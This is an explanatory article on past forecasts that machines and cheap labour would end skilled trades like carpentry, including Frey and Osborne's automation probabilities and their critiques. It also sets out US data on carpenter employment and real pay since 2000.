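# Forecasts that machines and cheap labour would end skilled trades such as carpentry, and what happened to demand for craftspeople

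## What carpenters do and how demand for them is measured

Carpentry is the trade of building, fitting and repairing structures made of wood and the materials that have partly replaced it, such as plywood, plasterboard and light steel. Like plumbing and electrical work, it is a skilled trade, a manual occupation that people learn over years on the job or in an apprenticeship. The economist David Autor observed in *Why Are There Still So Many Jobs?* (2015) that people have warned periodically for two centuries that machines would wipe out large numbers of ordinary jobs. Writers have made similar forecasts about cheap labour. Carpentry is a good test of such forecasts because machines took over a large share of the work, yet the United States still had about 890,000 carpentry jobs in 2025, according to *Carpenters*, the Bureau of Labor Statistics' profile of the occupation.

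Job numbers alone cannot show whether the forecasts were right. An occupation can survive while its members earn less, and householders may wait months for a good carpenter in a country where the number of carpenters is falling. Judging the forecasts also requires some knowledge of what carpenters do and a clear definition of rising demand for them.

### The branches of the trade

Most carpentry jobs follow the steps described in an older edition (2008–09) of the government profile *Carpenters*. The carpenter first does the layout, which means measuring, marking and arranging the material to suit the drawings and the building code. The carpenter then cuts and shapes the pieces, joins them with nails, screws, staples or glue, checks the work with levels and plumb bobs, and makes any adjustments needed. The skill required varies a good deal between branches of carpentry.

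Rough carpentry, or framing, produces the skeleton of a building, the studs that give walls and ceilings their shape. It is called "rough" because other surfaces will hide it, but the reference publisher EBSCO describes it as very skilled work. Formwork, in which carpenters build wooden moulds for wet concrete and later take them apart, has a lower reputation. Mitchel Mroz, a carpenter quoted in *With Our Hands*, a history of the trade in Massachusetts, called it "bull work", though he was remembering sites without cranes. William Haber, who surveyed the building industry in 1930, thought it needed only strength and moderate skill with hammer and rule.

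Finish carpentry covers the parts people see when a building is done, including doors, windows, floors, stairs, handrails, fitted cabinets, and the trim along the bottoms of walls. Repair work may draw on all the other branches. Much of it happens outside the construction industry, since factories, schools and hospitals employ their own carpenters to replace doors, ceiling tiles and broken furniture. The Canadian government's definition, in Job Bank's *Job description Rough Carpenter in Québec*, includes such maintenance departments.

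All these people work on site. American statistics put people who make wooden things in factories and workshops in a separate occupation, and their prospects look quite different. The Bureau of Labor Statistics' *Woodworkers* covers cabinetmakers, bench carpenters, furniture finishers and machine operators. Most of them work in manufacturing, often on an assembly line, and many tend computer-controlled saws and milling machines. A beginner can learn some of these jobs in a month or less, and full proficiency takes from several months to more than a year, whereas a skilled carpenter usually trains for three or four years. Woodworkers' median pay was $43,720 a year in May 2024, compared with $59,310 for carpenters, and the Bureau expects automation to keep reducing the number of woodworkers.

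Kitchen cabinets show the difference between woodworkers and carpenters. A woodworker, or a machine that a woodworker tends, makes the cabinet, and a carpenter hangs it on a wall that is seldom quite flat. Making cabinets is tradable work because a factory can do it far from the customer and ship the result, but a carpenter has to fit them on site.

The recorded number of carpenters also depends on how statisticians divide occupations. Some carpenters spend their days installing drywall (plasterboard), but official statistics also list drywall installers as a separate occupation. When work passes from general carpenters to these specialists, the count of carpenters can fall even though demand for walls hasn't changed.

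### Tasks, and what a machine does to them

Economists who study automation treat an occupation as a bundle of tasks, such as cutting a board or fitting a door. Dividing these tasks among specialists lets each person get faster, but someone then has to coordinate them. The balance between the added speed and the added coordination determines which tasks make up one job, an old argument that *The Rebundling of Freelance Work in the AI Age* (2026) applies to freelancers. A remodelling carpenter may frame a partition, hang the door, build stairs and fit cabinets on a single project, because bringing in a specialist for each would take a lot of arranging for a few hours' work. A large contractor with weeks of the same work may keep a carpenter on only concrete forms or scaffolding.

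This variety is a reason to be careful with the models. Autor and Thompson (2025), in *Expertise*, assume that every worker in an occupation must be able to do all of its tasks. That assumption fits remodellers much better than form builders.

The forecasters were thinking of displacement, which happens when a machine or another worker takes over a task that the trade used to do. Most carpenters cut wood by hand until the portable circular saw spread after the Second World War. Paul Weiner, another of the Massachusetts carpenters in *With Our Hands*, compared breaking your back over fifty boards in a day with cutting them in a few minutes. Carpenters still had to decide where to cut and make the piece fit a crooked opening. The saw was a complement to those tasks, meaning that it made them more valuable, because an hour of careful layout now led to far more finished work than before. Autor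 thinks this is generally true, because most work needs all of its steps, so making one of them cheaper or more reliable raises the value of the rest.

When a machine takes over part of a job, only people who can do the rest of it benefit. Autor gives the example of a construction worker who is expert with a shovel but cannot drive an excavator, and whose pay will generally fall as the machines advance. An apprentice whose only use to the crew was sawing would have been in the same position.

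A machine also changes the price of the finished job, and therefore how much work customers order. Suppose customers order 100 decks a year, each taking 100 hours of carpentry, and better tools cut the time to 80 hours. If decks become cheaper and customers order 110, carpenters' total work falls from 10,000 hours to 8,800. At 125 decks the total is 10,000 hours again, and above that carpenters have more work than before. The result depends on how many more decks customers order when the price falls, which can't be worked out from the tool alone.

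Deskilling is a change in methods that lets less trained people do work that once required a trained worker. It differs from displacement, though the two often happen together. Factories now supply doors already hung in their frames, which displaces the fiddly task of hanging the door on site. The remaining site work is quicker and simpler, and a less experienced worker can probably manage it. Even if the number of doors going into houses doesn't change, skilled carpenters lose the protection of being among the few people who could do the job.

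New building methods also add tasks to carpentry. Carpenters put up light steel framing as well as timber, and the Canadian definition of the trade includes it. Acemoglu and Restrepo (2019), in *Automation and New Tasks*, call the effect of such additions reinstatement, and argue that new tasks always raise the demand for labour. However, they find that in the American economy as a whole, displacement sped up and reinstatement weakened over the three decades before they wrote. Counting lost jobs misses much of this movement of tasks into and out of occupations. Freund and Mann (2025), in *Job Transformation, Specialization, and the Labor Market Effects of AI*, model occupations that survive automation with a different mix of tasks, and find that this change alone substantially raises some workers' earnings and lowers others'.

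### Four meanings of "demand rose"

A report that demand for carpenters has risen may mean that more people work as carpenters. This claim is the easiest to check, but it is fairly crude because a headcount doesn't measure hours. For example, ten carpenters working three days a week do less work than seven working five days.

The claim may instead be about real wages, meaning pay adjusted for the rise in consumer prices. In the United States, a quarter of carpenters are self-employed, many of them in house building and repair. The Bureau of Labor Statistics counts them in its total of jobs but collects no pay data from them, so its wage series leaves out many of the carpenters a householder is most likely to hire.

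Customers and builders usually use "demand" to mean that a carpenter is hard to get. The closest measures of this are the order backlog, which is the weeks of work a firm has already booked, and surveys in which builders name their worst problem. According to Phenomenal World's *Built Trades* (2021), the share of American homebuilders who put the cost and availability of labour first had risen every year since 2011. The article, on the work of the former union leader Mark Erlich, attributes this to employers who would not raise wages and to the decay of the system that used to train workers. The Economic Policy Institute's *No Sign of Labor Shortages in Construction* argues that there is no shortage if wages do not rise strongly. That test seems too strict for a single season, because builders often agree their prices in advance and a new carpenter takes years to train, but over a decade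 it is hard to dispute. A backlog can grow because more customers want work done or because fewer carpenters are available, and its length does not show which.

The last meaning is demand for expert craftspeople, who can do the trade's hardest tasks unsupervised. Demand for experts may rise while the average member of the trade gains nothing, which would show up as a growing pay gap between the two. No official series covers experts separately, so the usual substitutes are the pay gaps between experienced workers and beginners and between the best and worst paid. In May 2025 the top tenth of American carpenters earned more than $99,910 and the bottom tenth less than $40,410, a ratio of about 2.5. The ratio for factory woodworkers was 1.9 a year earlier, which fits the idea that site work leaves more room for skill to raise pay. But the carpenters' ratio was 2.8 in 2006, so the premium for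 experts has shrunk by this measure. The measure is rough because it doesn't separate high pay for skill from high pay in cities with strong unions and high rents.

These four things need not move together. For example, many new recruits can raise employment while holding down wages, and many retirements can cut employment while raising wages and lengthening the queue. The question for carpentry and related trades is which of the four happened, for which workers, and why.

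### Telling a demand change from a supply change

Wages and employment together give a first answer to why the number of carpenters in work changes. In a hypothetical town, 100 carpenters earn $30 an hour. Each extra dollar of hourly pay leads builders and householders to hire four fewer carpenters and draws six more people into the trade. Pay settles where the number of carpenters wanted equals the number willing to work.

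| What changes in the town | Hourly pay | Carpenters at work |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing | $30 | 100 |
| Customers want 20 more carpenters at any given wage | $32 | 112 |
| 20 carpenters retire and nobody replaces them | $32 | 92 |
| 20 newcomers arrive who can do the work | $28 | 108 |
| Customers want 20 more while 40 retire | $36 | 96 |

Extra customers and a wave of retirements each raise pay by two dollars, so only the number of people at work distinguishes the two causes. Demand has grown if wages and employment rise together, and supply has shrunk if wages rise while employment falls. In the town in the last line of the table, demand also grew, but the retirements hid it. A rise in pay with a fall in jobs therefore proves that supply shrank, but not that demand stayed the same.

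Bill Dupor and Marie Hogan apply the rule to consumer prices in *Supply, Demand and the Post-Lockdown Inflation Surge* (Federal Reserve Bank of St. Louis, 2025). They warn that it classifies changes without identifying the events behind them, and that it does not separate real price changes from general inflation. Carpenters' pay must therefore be adjusted for inflation before the rule is applied to it. In *Drivers of Wage and Employment Growth in Recent Years*, Dvorkin and Marks (2026) apply the method to American wages and jobs by industry, and find strong demand-driven growth in the goods-producing sectors in 2022. Official statistics count construction among these sectors, but a result for the whole group may not hold for construction alone.

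A stricter version appears in *Changes in Relative Wages, 1963–1987*, a study of 64 groups of American workers sorted by sex, schooling and experience. Take each group's change in pay relative to other workers, multiply it by the change in the group's share of the labour supply, and add up the products. If demand never moved, groups that grew would tend to lose ground in pay, and the sum could not be positive:

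sum over groups of (change in relative wage × change in relative supply) ≤ 0

From the mid-1960s to about 1980, the sum was negative in five of six comparisons. It was positive in every comparison with the mid-1980s, so supply alone cannot explain the changes in pay by then. Relative pay matters for carpenters too, because a pay rise that they share with everyone else may have causes outside construction.

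Deskilling makes changes in pay and employment harder to interpret because it affects the supply of workers. Autor and Thompson found that an occupation tends to shrink when it loses tasks, as it would if demand had dropped, while a change in the expertise it requires acts like a change in supply because it alters how many people qualify. In the imaginary town, simpler methods would have the same effect on pay and employment as the 20 newcomers. Autor and Thompson also concede that when a trade's pay rises and its numbers fall, the cause might be demand, because customers already had all they wanted.

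The average wage can mislead when the mix of workers changes. A firm with five apprentices at $20 an hour and five experts at $40 pays an average of $30. If orders fall and it lays off three apprentices, the average rises to just over $34, though nobody got a raise. By the rule, higher pay and lower employment should mean that supply shrank, but here demand fell. Grigsby's *Skill Heterogeneity and Aggregate Labor Market Dynamics* shows that when workers differ in skill, some pattern of falling and rising demand can nearly always produce this result. Comparing carpenters of similar experience from one year to the next would avoid the problem, but the percentiles that the Bureau of Labor Statistics publishes for the trade do not group workers by experience.

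## Who forecast the end of skilled manual work

Few of the people who forecast the end of skilled manual work made clear whether they meant fewer jobs, lower pay or less use for experts, and many gave no date. A forecast can be scored only if it names a countable outcome and a deadline. The best available test of the vaguer forecasts is whether the mechanism worked as the writer described it.

### Skill that passes into the machine

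Andrew Ure was a professor in Glasgow and an enthusiast for the new cotton mills. In *The Philosophy of Manufactures* (1835), he defined the most perfect manufacture as one that needs no manual labour at all. Labour was usually the largest expense in handicraft work, he wrote, but in the factory machines would gradually push skilled workers out until only "mere overlookers of machines" remained. He wanted skilled workers replaced partly to save wages and partly because, he complained, the more skilful a workman was, the more self-willed and intractable he tended to become, which made him a poor part of a mechanical system.

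Ure supported this with the accounts of a mill near Stockport. Its owner expected to save £50 a week by installing the self-acting mule, a spinning machine that automated much of the spinner's manual work, and dismissing nearly forty men who earned about 25 shillings each. Ure saw the same thing in engineering workshops, where planing machines, drilling machines and the self-acting lathe had taken over from men using files and drills.

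Ure's forecast proved largely wrong about its best example, the self-acting mule. In 1979 the economic historian William Lazonick showed that British mills kept employing men to run these machines, and that the men held their position into the twentieth century, partly through their unions and partly because they supervised their own assistants. Ure did not expect machines to reduce employment overall. He listed miners, engineers and shipbuilders among the people for whom steam engines created work, and in 1835 most shipbuilders worked in wood.

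Karl Marx quoted Ure at length in the first volume of *Capital* (1867). He agreed with Ure about how machines replace skill but deplored the result. He argued that when a machine takes over the tool, it also takes over the workman's skill in handling it, and the factory then needs only interchangeable attendants. He made an exception for the small group of workers who looked after and repaired the machinery, including joiners, the carpenters who do finer fitting. He gave no date for the change. Carpenters were alarmed when steam-powered planing mills began to turn out finished boards. But neither Ure's argument nor Marx's fits house building well, because a house stays in one place and its material can't be brought to a machine the way cotton is brought to one in a mill.

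### Rough ground

Herbert Simon, an American economist and a founder of artificial intelligence research, wrote an essay in 1960 about what companies would look like in 1985. He expected that in much less than twenty-five years machines would be technically able to replace people in every function of an organisation, which was wrong by decades. But he did not conclude that people would run out of work, because employers have to decide where a machine is worth most, not just what it can do.

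Suppose a robot can process 200 invoices or hang two doors in an hour, while a person can process 10 invoices or hang one door. Hanging a door takes the robot as long as processing 100 invoices, but takes the person only as long as processing 10. A firm with too few robots to do all the work will therefore have the person hang doors, which is where economists would say the person has a comparative advantage. Simon thought people would keep this advantage longest in work that required flexible use of eyes, hands and legs in rough surroundings, as on a building site. In 1985 computers processed a great many invoices but hung no doors, and Simon's forecast of which jobs machines would take over first proved much more accurate than his forecast of when.

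The argument has a limit. If robots become so plentiful that running another costs less than a worker's wage, the worker may still find a job, but perhaps not at a wage worth accepting.

Harry Braverman, who had trained as a coppersmith, returned to Marx's argument in *Labor and Monopoly Capital: The Degradation of Work in the Twentieth Century* (1974). He forecast deskilling more than unemployment. In his account, managers study how skilled workers do a job, then move the planning into an office and leave the shop floor with simple steps that lower-paid workers can learn. Machines speed this up, but it can begin without them.

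Braverman gave no figure that anyone could check later. In woodworking, his account fits factory work far better than work on building sites, which still takes years to learn. Carpenters might also have lost skilled work to factories if houses had been as easy to move as cabinets.

According to a 2025 article on the economics website Econlib, Jeremy Rifkin suggested in *The End of Work* (1995) that machines could eventually eliminate as many as two thirds of existing jobs, and considered manufacturing, farming and clerical work particularly vulnerable. Machines did take many of those jobs, but according to the article lasting mass unemployment did not follow, and almost 4.8 million Americans now work in computer occupations. That is a good answer about the total number of jobs, but displaced clerks did not necessarily become programmers. The article gives no date by which Rifkin expected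 these losses, so his forecast cannot be scored.

### How Frey and Osborne made their probabilities

In the best-known forecast of recent years, *The Future of Employment*, Frey and Osborne (2013) estimated that 47% of American employment was at high risk of computerisation. Carl Benedikt Frey studies the history and economics of technology at Oxford, where Michael Osborne works on machine learning. Their study had more than 4,100 citations by August 2019, according to *Behind the headline number*, a reappraisal by two Melbourne economists, Coelli and Borland (2019). Frey and Osborne put the probability of computerisation at 0.15 for electricians, 0.35 for plumbers, 0.72 for carpenters, and 0.92 for cabinetmakers and bench carpenters.

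They took their descriptions of jobs from O\*NET, a database that the US Department of Labor sponsors, and could match 702 occupations to employment figures. At a workshop in Oxford, they and a group of machine-learning researchers chose the 70 occupations they felt surest about and labelled each 1 or 0. A 1 meant that computer-controlled equipment could do every task in the job, given enough data. They labelled plumbers 0 and sheet metal workers 1, but did not label carpenters, cabinetmakers or electricians.

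Frey and Osborne then chose nine O\*NET ratings to represent what machines find hard. Finger dexterity, manual dexterity and cramped working positions stood for perception and manipulation. Originality and knowledge of fine arts stood for creativity, and social perceptiveness, negotiation, persuasion and caring for others stood for social intelligence. A statistical program, a Gaussian process classifier, learned from the 70 labelled occupations how the ratings went with the labels. It gave every occupation a score, f, and a standard formula turned the score into a number between 0 and 1:

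probability = 1 / (1 + e^(−f))

A score of zero gives 0.5, and a score of about 0.94 gives 0.72, the figure for carpenters. Their figure was fairly high because their nine ratings were more like those of the jobs the experts had marked 1 than those of the jobs marked 0.

Frey and Osborne tested the program by training it on half of the labelled occupations and trying it on the other half, repeating this a hundred times with different halves. Given one occupation marked 1 and one marked 0, it ranked them correctly about 89% of the time, compared with 50% for random guessing. This is a good result, but it measures agreement with the experts' opinions, which had not yet been tested against what happened in workplaces.

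The carpenters' 0.72 is therefore roughly the probability the program gave that carpentry belonged with the jobs that experts thought machines could do completely. It is not the share of carpenters who would lose their jobs, the share of their tasks that machines would take, or the chance of either by some year. Frey and Osborne wrote that they did not try to estimate how many jobs would actually disappear. They left out future wages, the price of machines, regulation and public resistance, and did not count the people whom automation frees for other tasks in the same job.

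Frey and Osborne are partly responsible for the confusion over their 47% figure. They wrote that the jobs at risk might be automatable over "perhaps a decade or two", and that readers could treat the probabilities as a rough timeline. In *Automation and the future of work*, Osborne and Frey (2018) again described the 47% as jobs "at risk of automation", which is accurate but easy to misread. In *Oops* (2022), ITIF, a Washington think tank on technology policy, treated the figure as an estimate that technology would probably eliminate 47% of jobs within 20 years, then pointed out that this had not happened.

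### Why the carpenters' number is weak

Frey and Osborne classed an occupation as high risk if its probability of automation was 0.7 or above, and carpenters only just qualified. A threshold of 0.75 would have put them at medium risk. The share of all jobs at high risk also depends on the threshold. When Coelli and Borland recalculated it for employees only, it was 48% with a threshold of 0.7, 64% with 0.5 and 31% with 0.9.

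The method's treatment of dexterity is a more serious problem for its forecasts about the manual trades. Frey and Osborne argued that robots handle irregular objects badly, especially in cluttered places, and doubted that engineers would fully solve this within a decade or two. Jobs that need skilled hands should therefore have received low probabilities of automation. Instead, the average manual dexterity rating was 22 in the low-risk occupations and 36 in the high-risk ones.

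Coelli and Borland suspect the hand-labelling was at fault. Among the 70 labelled occupations, dexterity had no clear relationship with whether the experts marked a job 1 or 0, so the labels gave the program little basis for treating it as an obstacle. The program learned that originality and social skills protect a job, and occupations that need dexterity tend to have low ratings for both. Coelli and Borland also doubt whether the method could represent a true bottleneck, which should be enough to prevent automation by itself. For example, if a machine can't reach behind a bath to fix a rotten joist, it can't do the job, even if the job requires no knowledge of fine arts.

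Some of the experts' labels were odd. In 2013 they marked accountants and auditors as fully automatable, although the O\*NET description of the job includes giving advice and some of the job's tasks involve interviewing staff. Coelli and Borland suggest that people who work on a technology may be inclined to expect a lot from it.

Frey and Osborne argued that site work is hard to automate because it needs constant adaptation to weather and irregular layouts, but that prefabrication moves part of it into factories, where conditions hardly vary and robots can do it. This is reasonable, but it did not produce the 0.72 probability of automation for carpenters, because none of the nine ratings they used records whether a job can move to a factory. They gave installers of manufactured buildings and mobile homes a probability of only 0.18, while carpenters' helpers, who fetch and hold things on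 site, got 0.92.

### How the high-risk occupations fared

Coelli and Borland compared Frey and Osborne's probabilities with changes in American employment from 2013 to 2018 across 701 occupations, to see whether occupations with higher probabilities had done worse than others. They didn't test whether 47% of jobs had vanished, because Frey and Osborne had not forecast that.

Employment in the high-risk group grew by about 7.4% over the five years, compared with 10.9% in the rest, a gap small enough to be chance. A line fitted across the full range of probabilities showed a clearer difference, with growth about 6.6 percentage points lower at a probability of 1 than at 0. On that line, an occupation with the carpenters' probability of 0.72 would have grown by 8.3%, and one with the electricians' 0.15 by 12.0%. But the probabilities explained only about 2% of the variation in growth between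 occupations, so they were almost no guide to a particular trade. The number of personal care aides, whose probability was 0.74, rose from 1.14 million to more than 2 million.

When Coelli and Borland added an older classification, which separates routine from non-routine jobs and manual from mental ones, most of the remaining connection disappeared. Routine office and sales jobs had grown by only about 1%, and the other three groups by 11 or 12%. The probabilities reflected real trouble in routine clerical work, but economists could already show this with the older, simpler classification.

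The Bureau of Labor Statistics reviewed 27 occupations that well-known writings on automation had used as examples of jobs at risk. Between 2008 and 2018 their combined employment rose by 7.5%, slightly more than the 6.6% for all occupations and close to the 7.8% that the Bureau had projected. Employment fell by 51% for telemarketers and 41% for computer programmers, but rose by 27.5% for labourers who move freight by hand. Frey and Osborne had estimated the probability of computerisation at 0.48 for programmers and 0.85 for freight labourers.

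Welders are the closest to a skilled building trade among the 27. Their numbers fell by 0.9% in that decade. They had fallen by 16.6% between 1999 and 2009, before the advances in robots and AI that caused the concern. The list does not include carpenters, plumbers or electricians, which suggests that writers on automation seldom used them as examples.

The Bureau also calculated that the popular reading of the 47% figure, in which that share of jobs disappears within 20 years, would mean losing about 27% of jobs each decade. Between 1999 and 2018, only 15% of occupations shrank by at least a quarter per decade, and they held 9% of jobs at the start. The popular reading would therefore have required a sharp break with the recent record. This counts against newspaper versions of the forecast more than against Frey and Osborne.

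Neither test is final, because the forecast's "a decade or two" from 2013 could run until 2033. The Bureau's decade also began five years before Frey and Osborne published, and Coelli and Borland's test covers only five years after publication. But a ranking of occupations can be checked before the forecast period ends, and this one has so far added little to what economists knew without it.

### The 2018 estimate for construction

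The forecast that deals most directly with carpenters is *The Potential Economic Consequences of a Highly Automated Construction Industry* (January 2018), a joint study by the University of Illinois Labor Education Program and the Midwest Economic Policy Institute. The university describes it as a "theoretical assessment". The news coverage was less cautious. *Construction Automation Could Kill Millions of Jobs* (2018), in DWM, a trade magazine for door and window makers, reported that machines could replace up to 49% of construction workers by 2057, about 2.7 million people. It quoted Robert Bruno, who co-wrote the study, as saying that the effects were probably a matter of "when— not if". The magazine also said that carpenters who install doors and windows might be safe for a while.

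According to Tank Transport's *Robots Will Disrupt Construction Industry* (2018), the researchers reached the number by taking the government's job counts for a handful of building trades, assuming that each trade would grow by 6.5% a decade until 2057, and multiplying the results by the consulting firm McKinsey's estimates of automation potential. McKinsey's estimate for carpenters was about 50%, and the trade news site Construction Dive gives the resulting loss as 435,000 carpenters.

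If 435,000 is half, the researchers expected 870,000 carpenters in 2057 before accounting for automation. Growth of 6.5% per decade over four decades multiplies the starting number by about 1.29, so they started with roughly 676,000. This is close to the 2025 total without the self-employed, so the estimate seems to leave them out, although many of them repair existing houses, which is probably the hardest part of the trade to automate.

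The larger weakness is inferring how many workers will lose their jobs from how many tasks machines will do. *Trainers Sharpen Worker Skills for Automation*, in the construction magazine ENR, describes the same study as estimating that automation will do about half of American craft workers' tasks. That would make half the workers unnecessary only if customers ordered the same amount of building as before and the remaining workers took on no new tasks. The study assumed steady growth of 6.5% a decade, with no extra orders when building becomes cheaper.

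The 2018 shares and the Oxford probabilities measure different things, but one might expect them to put the trades in a similar order.

| Trade | Frey and Osborne: probability that machines could do the whole job | 2018 estimate: share of the work with automation potential |
|---|---|---|
| Electricians | 0.15 | 42% |
| Plumbers | 0.35 | 50% |
| Carpenters | 0.72 | 50% |
| Painters | 0.75 | 90% |
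| Roofers | 0.90 | 31% |
| Cabinetmakers | 0.92 | not covered |

Of the five building trades, roofers are the safest in one study and the most threatened in the other. Frey and Osborne's estimates for plumbers and carpenters are far apart, while the 2018 estimates are level. The two studies, published five years apart, imply opposite choices for a young person deciding between roofing and plumbing. Neither was based on observing a machine do either job.

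The 2018 estimate comes closest of these forecasts to being testable, because it gives a trade, a number and a year. A count of around 435,000 payroll carpenters in 2057 would support it, and a count near 870,000 would refute it. A count between the two would be hard to interpret, because the estimate was of workers replaced relative to a future without automation, which nobody can observe.

### Safe trades and coming robots

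Since 2025 much public advice has taken the opposite view of building work from Frey and Osborne. In a June 2025 interview Geoffrey Hinton, who shared a Nobel Prize for his work on neural networks, suggested training as a plumber because machines would need a long time to match people at physical work. A month later, according to a headline that Econlib quotes, the head of Ford warned that AI would wipe out half of white-collar jobs. Such warnings make manual trades look like the safe choice, even when the trades aren't mentioned.

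Researchers who measure exposure to AI have reached a similar view. In *A theory-based AI automation exposure index*, Schaal (2025) had AI models score about 19,000 O\*NET tasks based on how much people's ability at the task varies, how much data exists to train a machine on it, how well existing algorithms suit it, and how much tacit knowledge it needs, meaning know-how that can't be fully put into rules. Management and science jobs were the most exposed, and maintenance, farming and construction jobs the least. The index is based on Moravec's paradox, the observation that machines often do well at tasks people find hard, such as advanced mathematics, and badly at tasks people do without thinking, such as picking up a tool from a crowded bench. Brookings (2026) examined 164 building-related occupations, including carpentry, and notes that the sector consistently ranks low on existing measures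 of exposure.

These findings support Hinton's advice for the near future, with a large reservation. In about twelve years carpenters went from the high-risk group to one of the safest because researchers had a different kind of machine in mind, while the work itself hardly changed. Schaal found no positive relationship between the new index and those that came before large language models, and concedes that this mismatch raises doubts about the whole field. Low exposure to software that writes and reasons also gives carpenters little protection against a robot that can lift plasterboard. Data is one of Schaal's four factors, and the shortage of data on manual work will shrink if companies record enough of that work.

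The opposite forecast is that robots will reach the trades too. In October 2025 Elon Musk, whose company Tesla is developing a humanoid robot, wrote that AI and robots would replace all jobs and that work would become optional, but he gave no date. In the comments below the Econlib article, a reader who runs a concrete business looked forward to driverless trucks delivering around the clock to automated sites, and thought this would lead to more building. Another reader argued that the comparative advantage argument would matter little in a world with 300 billion robots, where hardly anyone would accept a wage below the cost of running one. Both readers could be right at different times. While robots are scarce, cheaper concrete should bring more work for the people who do everything else on site, and the second reader's scenario depends on an enormous number of robots.

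Few forecasts in this debate give dates, and phrases such as "a long time" and "all jobs" are too vague to check. MarketWatch ran a headline in July 2025 saying that AI would take readers' jobs within 18 months, or by January 2027. A 2018 survey of people attending AI conferences, which Schaal describes, gives longer and more useful deadlines. The median respondent expected AI to be able to do 60% of human tasks within ten years, by 2028, and gave it an even chance of being able to do 90% within 25 years, by 2043. The survey covered what machines would be able to do, so even an accurate forecast would not show how many carpenters still had work.

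## Employment, pay and waiting times

In 2013, the year of Frey and Osborne's forecast, about 712,000 Americans worked full time as employed carpenters. By 2023 the number had grown by a third, to 942,000, and the forecast seemed badly wrong about carpenters. By 2025 it had fallen to 757,000, losing most of that growth, so any verdict on the trade depends heavily on which years are compared.

### The number of carpenters

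The yearly counts come from the Bureau of Labor Statistics' *Employed full time*, a table that starts in 2000 and is based on a household survey. The number was 992,000 that year, 1.21 million in 2005 during the housing boom, and 669,000 in 2010, after the crash. The 2025 figure is 13% above that low, but 24% below the 2000 level and 38% below the 2005 peak. Over the last ten years the number fell by about 6%, while total American employment grew by 10.9%, according to FOX 10 Phoenix's *The 10 fastest-growing jobs in America over the next decade* (2026), a news report on the Bureau's latest projections.

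The Bureau of Labor Statistics table leaves out part-time workers and all self-employed people, even those who have set up a company. A carpenter who leaves a contractor to work directly for householders therefore drops out of the count while still working in the trade.

The survey is also noisy. It put the number of carpenters at 870,000 in 2017, 973,000 in 2018 and 873,000 in 2019. The number of full-time carpenters probably did not rise and fall by 100,000 within two years. Only about one American worker in 190 is a carpenter, so the survey reaches few of them, and a small change in who answers can move the estimate a lot.

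The Bureau of Labor Statistics also publishes a broader total that includes part-timers and the self-employed. That total was 959,000 in 2024, according to O\*NET OnLine's *National Employment Trends*, which reprints the Bureau's figures, and the Bureau now gives 889,700 for 2025. The drop of 69,300 is close to the household table's drop of 76,000 that year, which suggests that carpenters did lose jobs.

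The Bureau of Labor Statistics takes the self-employed part of its total from the same household survey, so the two counts are not independent and this confirmation is weaker than it looks. Each edition's total is also the starting point for a new ten-year projection rather than part of a yearly series, so a change of method could account for some of the difference. The direction of the change is more believable than its exact size.

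In the earlier edition the Bureau expected just over a million carpentry jobs in 2034. It now expects 924,700 in 2035, which is 4% growth from the lower starting point but still fewer jobs than it counted in 2024. It expects construction trades as a whole to grow by 6%.

The two counts also differ on the number of carpenters who work for an employer. A quarter of the 889,700 are self-employed, which leaves roughly 667,000 jobs with an employer. The household table has 757,000 employees, even though it leaves out part-timers. Its median pay is also lower, at about $53,000 over a full year, compared with $60,580 in the Bureau's survey of employers. This is probably because some people who describe themselves as carpenters work for cash or appear on their employer's books as labourers, which would raise the household count and lower its median pay.

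### Pay after inflation

According to the Bureau of Labor Statistics, the median full-time carpenter earned $528 a week in 2000, $623 in 2010 and $1,019 in 2025. Pay nearly doubled in 25 years, but consumer prices rose by about 87% over the same period. To find the growth in real wages, divide the growth in pay by the growth in prices:

(1,019 ÷ 528) ÷ 1.87 ≈ 1.03

Carpenters' real pay rose by about 3% in a quarter of a century. Since 2010, it has risen by about 11%, after adjusting for a rise in prices of about 48%.

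| Year | Full-time employed carpenters | Median weekly pay | The same in 2025 prices | Real change from that year to 2025 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2000 | 992,000 | $528 | $990 | +3% |
| 2005 | 1,213,000 | $556 | $920 | +11% |
| 2009 | 734,000 | $662 | $990 | +3% |
| 2010 | 669,000 | $623 | $920 | +11% |
| 2015 | 802,000 | $687 | $930 | +9% |
| 2020 | 756,000 | $892 | $1,110 | −8% |
| 2024 | 833,000 | $929 | $950 | +7% |

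Moving the starting year from 2009 to 2010 changes the gain from 3% to 11%, although little about carpentry can have changed in those twelve months. A writer can therefore pick a starting year that shows carpenters prospering, such as 2010, or declining, such as 2020.

Real pay was about 3% lower in 2024 than in 2000, so the whole gain since 2000 depends on a single jump of nearly 10% in 2025. The Bureau's survey of employers shows no such jump. In that survey, carpenters' median annual pay rose 2.1%, from $59,310 in May 2024 to $60,580 in May 2025, slightly less than inflation.

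American carpenters' real pay, averaged over three-year periods to reduce noise, was about 1% lower in 2023–2025 than in 2000–2002 and about 7% higher than in 2010–2012. It is safest to say that real pay has been flat overall since 2000, with a fall followed by a recovery.

Some of the year-to-year movement in median pay probably reflects who kept their jobs. Since 2000, the number of full-time carpenters has fallen by more than 8% in seven different years, and real median pay rose in five of them. Between 2007 and 2009, 448,000 full-time carpentry jobs disappeared while median pay rose by about 4% after inflation. Employers were hardly competing for carpenters during a housing crash. They seem to have laid off their lower-paid workers first, which pushed up the median. The same thing happened in 2020, when the number fell by 13% and real pay rose by 7%. That entire rise disappeared when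 hiring recovered in 2021. Pay also rose in 2025 while the number of carpenters fell. A shortage of carpenters would produce the same pattern, but then the survey of employers should have shown some of it too.

### Demand or supply since 2000

The demand-or-supply rule is based on whether pay and employment moved in the same direction. The years 2009 and 2020 are unsuitable as end years for this comparison because the layoff effect was at its worst then.

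| Period | Full-time employed carpenters | Real median pay | Main change under the rule |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2000–2006 | +20% | −4% | Supply grew |
| 2006–2010 | −44% | −3% | Demand fell |
| 2010–2019 | +30% | +12% | Demand grew |
| 2019–2025 | −13% | −1% | Demand and supply both fell |

The housing boom raised demand for carpenters between 2000 and 2006, since builders hired a fifth more of them. Carpenters already in the trade had plenty of work, but their real pay fell slightly, so the number of people able and willing to do the work must have grown faster than demand.

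In the crash, the rule indicates that demand fell, as expected, but employment dropped by 44% and pay by only 3%. If pay had adjusted freely, it should have dropped much further as laid-off carpenters competed for the remaining jobs. Employers are generally reluctant to cut wages, and many carpenters left the trade or worked for themselves. In 2010 pay had not settled at the level where the number of jobs matches the number of people who want them, as the rule assumes.

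The number of full-time carpenters and their real pay both grew substantially from 2010 to 2019, while researchers were publishing forecasts about automation. This is the best evidence in these figures that demand for carpenters can rise, but most of the growth was a recovery from a collapse. In 2019 there were still 28% fewer full-time carpenters than in 2005, and real pay was about 5% higher than in 2000.

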